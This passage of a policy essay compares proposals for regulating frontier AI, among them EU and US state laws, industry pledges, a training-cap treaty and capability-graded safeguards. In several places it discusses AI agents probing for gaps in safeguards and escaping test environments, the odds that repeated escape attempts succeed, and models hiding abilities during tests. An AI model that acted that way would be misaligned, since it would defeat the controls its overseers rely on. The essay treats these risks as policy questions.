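where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25 and falls under stricter rules, though it may be hardly more dangerous.

The larger problem, as with chip controls, is that developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold and 4% of California's. The European Commission can partly correct for this by changing its threshold or by designating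 a model that falls below it.

A revenue test exempts universities and small start-ups from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a company with $10 billion from investors and no product. Classifying by use suits software that does one task, such as sorting job applications, but it fits a general model poorly because the same model may write cover letters and find security flaws.

The size of the possible harm comes closest to what a graded scheme is supposed to measure, but someone has to forecast it, usually the developer.

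### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses, which include hiring, credit checks and many police tasks, require risk management, records and human oversight. A company running a chatbot generally has to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on spam filters.

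The bans have applied since February 2025. In July 2026 the Union postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

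The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the laws in force, these rules come closest to letting an outside body refuse a release, although a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval beforehand. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge it by. The duties also apply only when a developer places the model on the European market, so they might not cover a model that an American company kept entirely for its own research, even if that model could break out of a test environment.

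### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which the European rules may not cover. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The largest European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

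SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer write them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that expects such disputes has a reason to promise less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older areas of law rather than SB 53.

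New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

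Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, all of which Anthropic supported. He explains that nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take, so laws written then could easily have missed the real ones. Disclosure was supposed to provide the evidence for stricter rules. By June he thought that evidence existed, and he wanted a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft.

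### The White House Accord

The US federal government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord could still make outside audits normal, but it doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it. A company that did sign can ignore an inconvenient finding without breaking any law, and an auditor without the power to stop a release depends on the company's board to act.

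### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would give the government a narrow power to block AI models. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises a Politico report based on accounts from three people familiar with the effort. The government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

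Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under this framework. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

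The draft bill uses the same figures for deaths and damage as SB 53. The California law uses them to define the risks a developer has to assess and describe, while the draft bill makes them part of the test for stopping a model. That test also requires the risk to be "imminent", which makes it much harder to meet. Suppose evaluators found that a model could guide a trained biologist through most of the work on a weapon, but they knew of nobody planning an attack. The risk would be serious and foreseeable, yet a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead put the burden of proof on the company.

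### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed considerably stronger principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table combines the accounts in Diario TI and Parekh (2026), the latter published in the newsletter *AI*. The newsletter lists what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
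| Risk assessment | An assessment when training or internal use of a frontier model begins, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, and a regulator that can block release, training or internal use | Works with METR and with British and American government testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors have | Has begun to admit them |
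| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | A block on models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could go further in most areas. A developer that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

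Several of these ideas would extend regulation to the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened. The pacing principle is the least developed. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation but would leave a qualified agency to set them. That agency would face the same measurement problem that METR faced at Anthropic.

thezvi doubts that the reports and tests would have teeth, because a determined company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. He also thinks that the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could settle this by requiring access and imposing secrecy on the evaluators, as bank supervision does.

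### How much a waiting period slows things down

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei accepts that developers will use AI as an assistant in this work, but he wants to prevent a model from building its successor with no human involvement. The limit would impose a wait so that people had time to study a new model before it influenced the next one. He compares this wait to a control rod in a reactor. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

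The wait would cover only the newest model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. The delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Their figures could be off if the forecasting model is wrong about how fast AI will improve itself, but their explanation for the small delay doesn't depend on that model's details.

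The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the 14-day version in particular. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by only 84 days, even if all other research stopped during each one. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is much less than he wants from the law. The wait may still help Anthropic learn whether two weeks of study turns up anything its ordinary tests miss.

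The company gave up more to take its other steps. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and says no incident caused the delay. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are doing the same. Anthropic also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. But Amodei calls these measures experiments, so the company can drop any of them.

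### OpenAI's moving limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

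The proposal is therefore an if-then rule for the whole industry. It relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives government no specific role, as Diario TI points out. Nobody would have clear authority to judge whether a developer had demonstrated enough, or to stop one that went ahead anyway.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The proposal follows an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted shared measures of progress, according to People Matters. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

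perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pn)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better.

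Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it keeps improving after a model has got full marks on an exam. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common yardstick. But companies could not compare their published scores directly, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 100 tokens with a perplexity of 8, and another into 150 tokens with a perplexity of 4. They predict the page equally well, since 8^100 equals 4^150. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character on a shared text. They would have to keep that text secret, or it might appear in a model's training data.

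A more serious doubt is that a model's skill at predicting text may not track how dangerous it is. Training by reward, more time to reason, or better tools can each make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore need very different safeguards. OpenAI would use the measure alongside other evaluations, and would have to rely mainly on those to identify particular dangers.

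### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and argues that slowing down is not enough.

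A permanent ban makes sense if no safeguard could control such a system, just as some engineers would limit how large a disaster could be, however unlikely it was. Enforcing the ban would require a test for a kind of system that nobody has built. Models already beat most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, and a developer learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it. Inspectors would probably need to check something they could measure earlier, such as the amount of computation, which has the weaknesses described above.

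### Objections from both sides

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks Amodei's plan would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Firms that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out newcomers, and nobody would restrain officials with the power to switch off a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His objection about newcomers is weaker against rules that exempt small companies, though a challenger would have to pay the full cost of complying just as it caught up with the leaders. His objection about officials is harder to answer, although in June Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism, and courts could review each decision to block a model.

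Others fear that rules at home would let China take the lead. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. According to The National, he would protect the lead with tighter export controls, including those in three bills before Congress, and stronger security for model weights. This argument favours short delays over long ones, and it also supports protecting weights well, since their theft could eliminate the lead at once.

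Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. Companies could then carry on with official approval. This objection is strong against a regulator that approves every model it can't prove dangerous, but weaker against one that refuses approval when the evidence is unclear. A regulator that strict, however, might refuse nearly every model.

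Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic. He says the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was the October draft, which did almost none of what Amodei now recommends. Anthropic could answer him by supporting a bill that contains the five principles.

### A treaty to cap training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, propose an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the delay might be a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and press other states to join,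 with sanctions if necessary.

The agreement would sort training runs into three tiers.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |

People could go on using existing models, but the coalition would ban training new ones with a tenth or more of the computing power at which European law presumes a systemic risk. This would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

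To verify compliance, governments would first look for existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone whose chips together had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking, so that inspectors could visit less often.

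The 16-chip limit leaves a modest gap. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a small group could do some training that needed approval without getting it. Reaching 10^24 would take about five years. A group that secretly linked 100 such sites could in principle reach 10^24 in under three weeks, but it would have to buy 1,600 chips without the coalition noticing.

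Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They accept the drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity. Someone who thinks this is far less likely could reasonably prefer Amodei's plan.

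The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the limit on computation, so the treaty would also prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade the inspections. But a researcher can work out a better training method with a laptop and a few colleagues, without the chips and large supply of electricity that could reveal a hidden data centre. If enough of that work continued in secret, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually the clusters it needed to find would be too small to detect.

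## Should safeguards for AI be graded by capability?

Developers' thresholds, Amodei's principles and the proposed treaty share the idea that more capable AI systems should have stricter safeguards. The argument for this needs six premises, which are listed in the table with a suggested response if each one is false.

| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The worst harm an AI system could cause grows with its capability | Grade by something else, such as the tools and networks it can reach |
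| The worse a harm would be, the rarer it has to be | Spend the money wherever it saves the most lives |
| Someone can find out how capable a model is in time to act | Treat every new model as dangerous, or accept some surprises |
| Safeguards strong enough for each level of capability exist | Use the model less, or don't build it |
| The rule covers enough developers for long enough | Treat restriction as a way to gain time, and use the time |
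| The safeguards don't cause a worse harm than they prevent | Choose milder ones, or protect the likely victims instead |

### Capability and circumstances

If one model can do everything another can and more, the worst harm anyone could do with the more capable model must be at least as great. A program that only plays chess, for example, can't help anyone rob a bank. This argument is the best reason to tie harm to capability, but it holds only if everything else stays the same, including the tools a model can use and the defences of the people it might hurt.

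Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these circumstances usually matter more than the model. They argued this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) and extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving away a password. The criminal might use AI to scan social media, pick a victim and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model that writes the message isn't given the fake website it leads to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

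Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training. If a criminal sends a million emails, filters stop 99 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of the rest fool their recipients, he gets 200 victims. A better model that doubles his success rate gets him 400, but filters that stop 99.5 per cent bring the number back to 200.

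Capability can also be a poor guide to which models do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. By 2024 they and their colleagues had found that open models posed little marginal risk in finding software flaws, but a substantial one in making sexual images of people without their consent. An image generator that can't write code may do more of that harm than a frontier model.

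Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse images, which are harmful however they are used. They also gave software flaws a low rating before models could build working attacks on browsers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

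The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for both sides. A closed network would have stopped even very capable agents, but less capable agents would probably not have got far through an open one. A rule based only on capability would require the same safeguards for a model sealed inside a test as for an equally capable one with the company's passwords. More capable models still deserve closer scrutiny, because capability sets an upper limit on the harm a model could do if the surrounding defences failed.

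### Rarity without reliable probabilities

Few people would accept a disaster that kills a million as often as one that kills ten. That principle is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the cards, but people who forecast AI catastrophes have nothing comparable. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

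Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and estimates of its probability range from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The expected loss is between $1 billion and $1 trillion. A safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million is worth buying on any of these estimates, but one that costs $100 billion is worth buying only if the probability is above one in 100. The lack of good probabilities is therefore a much better objection to expensive safeguards than to cheap ones.

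Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. But astronomers had years before any possible impact and could study the asteroid without adding to the danger, whereas AI developers keep training more capable models while the research goes on.

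Acting on a worst case can do great harm if the danger isn't there. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) compare the case for invading Iraq to the precautionary principle in environmental law, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The American and British governments argued that waiting for proof of Iraq's weapons was too dangerous, and that Iraq had to show it had none. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Stern and Wiener want officials to weigh all the risks a measure would create against those it would reduce. By that test, safeguards that a government can easily reverse, such as a three-month delay to a release, have a clear advantage because they do less harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

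### Finding out in time

Tests have sometimes given useful warnings. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When two companies' models reach a similar level, governments can expect others to follow.

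The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a developer may also prefer not to look for such abilities, because a company that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may have to admit that it is selling something dangerous that it can't fix. They want outsiders to do this testing and the results to be used as an early warning.

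Capability tests give better grounds for tightening safeguards than for relaxing them. A model that breaks into a well-protected system clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may be hiding it, or may only need a better prompt.

Developers can allow for slow preparation by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes m months to prepare, the trigger should be

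trigger = dangerous level / 2^(m/d)

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures models' cyber ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert, and found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. If the danger begins at 40-hour tasks and the safeguard takes 16 months to prepare, preparation should start when models can complete 10-hour tasks, two doublings earlier. If the length doubled every four months, preparation would have to start at 2.5 hours, and many harmless models would trigger it.

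### If no safeguard is strong enough

Safeguards for moderately capable models have improved along with the models, as the better classifiers and GPT-6 Astra's higher refusal rate show. For the most capable models, it is doubtful that strong enough safeguards exist. Probably no developer can stop the best state hackers from stealing its weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals will always be easy to get around, because a model seldom has information about how its answer will be used.

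Like the owner of the chemical plant, a developer with weak safeguards could compensate by relying on them less often, for instance by running the model only on a few important problems under close supervision. If even that were too dangerous, the developer would have to wait for better safeguards before training the model.

Developers are under pressure to use the best safeguards they have and carry on. If they do, the strictest tier requires only what is already available, and safeguards stop increasing with capability where the possible harm is greatest. A developer that intends to follow its scheme therefore has to decide in advance what it will give up if the safeguards aren't ready.

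### Safeguards against something that looks for gaps

Plutonium and viruses don't look for gaps in the barriers around them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Banks and prisons have long had to allow for people looking for gaps in their safeguards. Stern and Wiener urge governments to work out how terrorists will respond to each new measure, and AI developers can do the same for their agents. But a burglar gets tired, fears prison and can try only so many doors, whereas an agent in training may make thousands of attempts, and copies of it can share what they find. A failure rate that would be excellent for a bank vault may therefore be too high for an AI agent. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after 10,000 independent attempts and more than 99 per cent after 50,000.

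Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have advantages too. A developer can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences outside the model. They regard deception as an important engineering problem for developers to work on during development and after release. That may be right, but engineers usually learn from failures they can see, and successful deception produces few visible failures.

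The most dependable safeguards are those the system can't influence, such as a missing network cable or a password it never receives. Security engineers call the general rule "least privilege", which means a program should have only the access its task requires. But access is often what makes an agent useful, since it can't repair a company's software without being able to read it.

### How long a restriction lasts

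A rule that binds only a few leading developers works until someone it doesn't cover has an equally capable model. Researchers usually estimate how long that will take by measuring how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
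| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

Epoch AI puts the general gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities, in *Open-weight models*, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is based on the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, argues that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months.

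In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to track the most capable models in the world at any given time, which governments can do because these models need enormous computing clusters. The other is to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from terrorists. The second aim gets harder every year because the cost of matching a given ability falls so fast. Toner compares it to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

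Sandberg's survey of technology bans, in *Differential Technology Development*, supports the distinction. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide, and to fail when people have strong reasons to develop it and can do so cheaply and out of sight. Training a frontier model requires large facilities, though many people want the results. People can run a downloaded model without a large facility or anyone's permission.

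Toner concludes that the time before a dangerous ability spreads is an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which to build defences. Its length is

B = w + g

where w is the warning before any frontier model has the ability and g is the gap before it becomes widely available. With three months' warning and a gap of six months, defenders have nine months. If the defences take 18 months to build, people are exposed for the other nine. Doubling the gap to 12 months would reduce the exposure to three.

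Better forecasts would increase w, and a short, targeted restriction would increase g. Withholding a new model from the public may also lengthen the gap, because competitors can't train their own models on its answers. But the gap does little good unless defenders use it to prepare. In The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

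Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give a related reason to invest in defences in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024): controlling who develops and gets AI becomes harder as developers multiply, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation reduces the harm from an ability that has already spread, but Toner doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also favour building up defences, admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the American government has done little of this so far, partly because many agencies would have to cooperate.

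They also accept in that essay that limiting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. Their position is therefore fairly close to Toner's. They still disagree with anyone who wants to restrict an ability indefinitely, and the lag figures support their view.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who want strict limits on AI often point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find that both technologies need physical inputs that few can get. The United States and China, for example, control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Klyman and Piliero consider this an important similarity, but they think the differences between the technologies matter more.

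| | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, for every bomb | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a bomb | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Peaceful use | A power station can run without bomb-grade material | The same model can help design a drug or a nerve agent |
| Who builds them | Governments | Mostly companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023, against two by governments |

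The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore works fairly well for training a frontier model, but badly for controlling one after its weights are public. Scarce material was also only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting its spread took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

When discussing accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, because a country with careless reactors mostly harms its own people, who object. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because an agent that gets onto the internet can do damage in any country.

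Klyman and Piliero draw different lessons from the Cold War. One is that governments can restrict behaviour even when they can't restrict a technology. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed not to operate them dangerously close together, and to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest giving similar notice of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also say that the United States shared coded-lock technology for weapons with the Soviet Union, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. For the same reason, a country might benefit from giving a rival a method that makes AI systems easier to control.

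Rival governments also share an interest in stopping terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of American and Chinese delegations explored whether their countries could cooperate against misuse of AI by non-state groups. Such cooperation would cover many more developers than a rule in one country, but each government would have to trust the other with information about its most capable models.

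### Easy nukes

The physical difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium was a matter of luck. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Punishment would not be enough either, because a few people would destroy a city even if it meant their own death.

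Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping individuals before they act, states become much better at cooperating with each other, or people's motives become much less varied. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

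He describes preventive policing as the general remedy for attacks by individuals. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software watches for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, or roughly $1.1 trillion for eight billion people.

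Catching the right people would be very hard. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. He also suggests that after the loss of several cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would allow 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the system could wrongly select at most one person in 10,000.

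Bostrom himself also warns that universal surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute everyone else, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let anyone try an alternative. He adds that such a system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so a society that waited for proof would act too late. Building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off would avoid some of the harm, but a later government could switch it on.

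In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would think it implausible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. They could then burn the whole surface with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The example shows that a society may have avoided disaster for a long time because nobody knew how to cause one. Nielsen wants a replacement for unrestricted science that keeps most of the benefits of a free society, but admits he struggles to say what it would be.

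### When safeguards do more harm than good

The best reason to think today's AI safeguards do less harm than they prevent is that they are much milder than a freedom tag, and most affect a few companies rather than the whole public. But pressure for stricter safeguards could grow as dangerous models become cheaper to run. If only ten companies can run such a model, inspectors can watch those companies, but once anyone can run it at home, restricting it means watching people's homes. Strict control therefore does the least harm early on, while few people have the ability.

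Narayanan and Kapoor think even moderate restrictions could backfire. If restrictions leave a few companies supplying everyone, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as computer worms spread among the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. A model that can't look for software flaws also can't help people repair them. Making refusals more accurate would put privacy at risk, since a model needs more of a user's private data to judge his purpose better, and hackers could steal that data.

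In the 1990s the United States misjudged which safeguards encryption needed when it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving officials a way to read private messages. Narayanan and Kapoor note that courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Keeping the restrictions might have helped the police catch some criminals, but it would have left everyone else's money less secure.

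These objections are stronger against some safeguards than others. A permanent licence that only five companies can get concentrates power much more than a three-month delay before release. Bostrom himself points to narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Safeguards that restrict more people or last longer should require stronger evidence.

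### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company has a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploit them. Testers can measure this ability unusually well because an attack on a copy of the software either works or fails. The possible harm is large but mostly repairable, and the same ability lets defenders find the flaws first.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to earlier tools that were "superhuman" at finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been free to download for years, and defenders, who know their own systems best, have gained from them. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that for a time in the early internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

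Open-weight models haven't fully caught up with the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers compared models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model but scored much lower. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, so anyone can use whatever ability it has.

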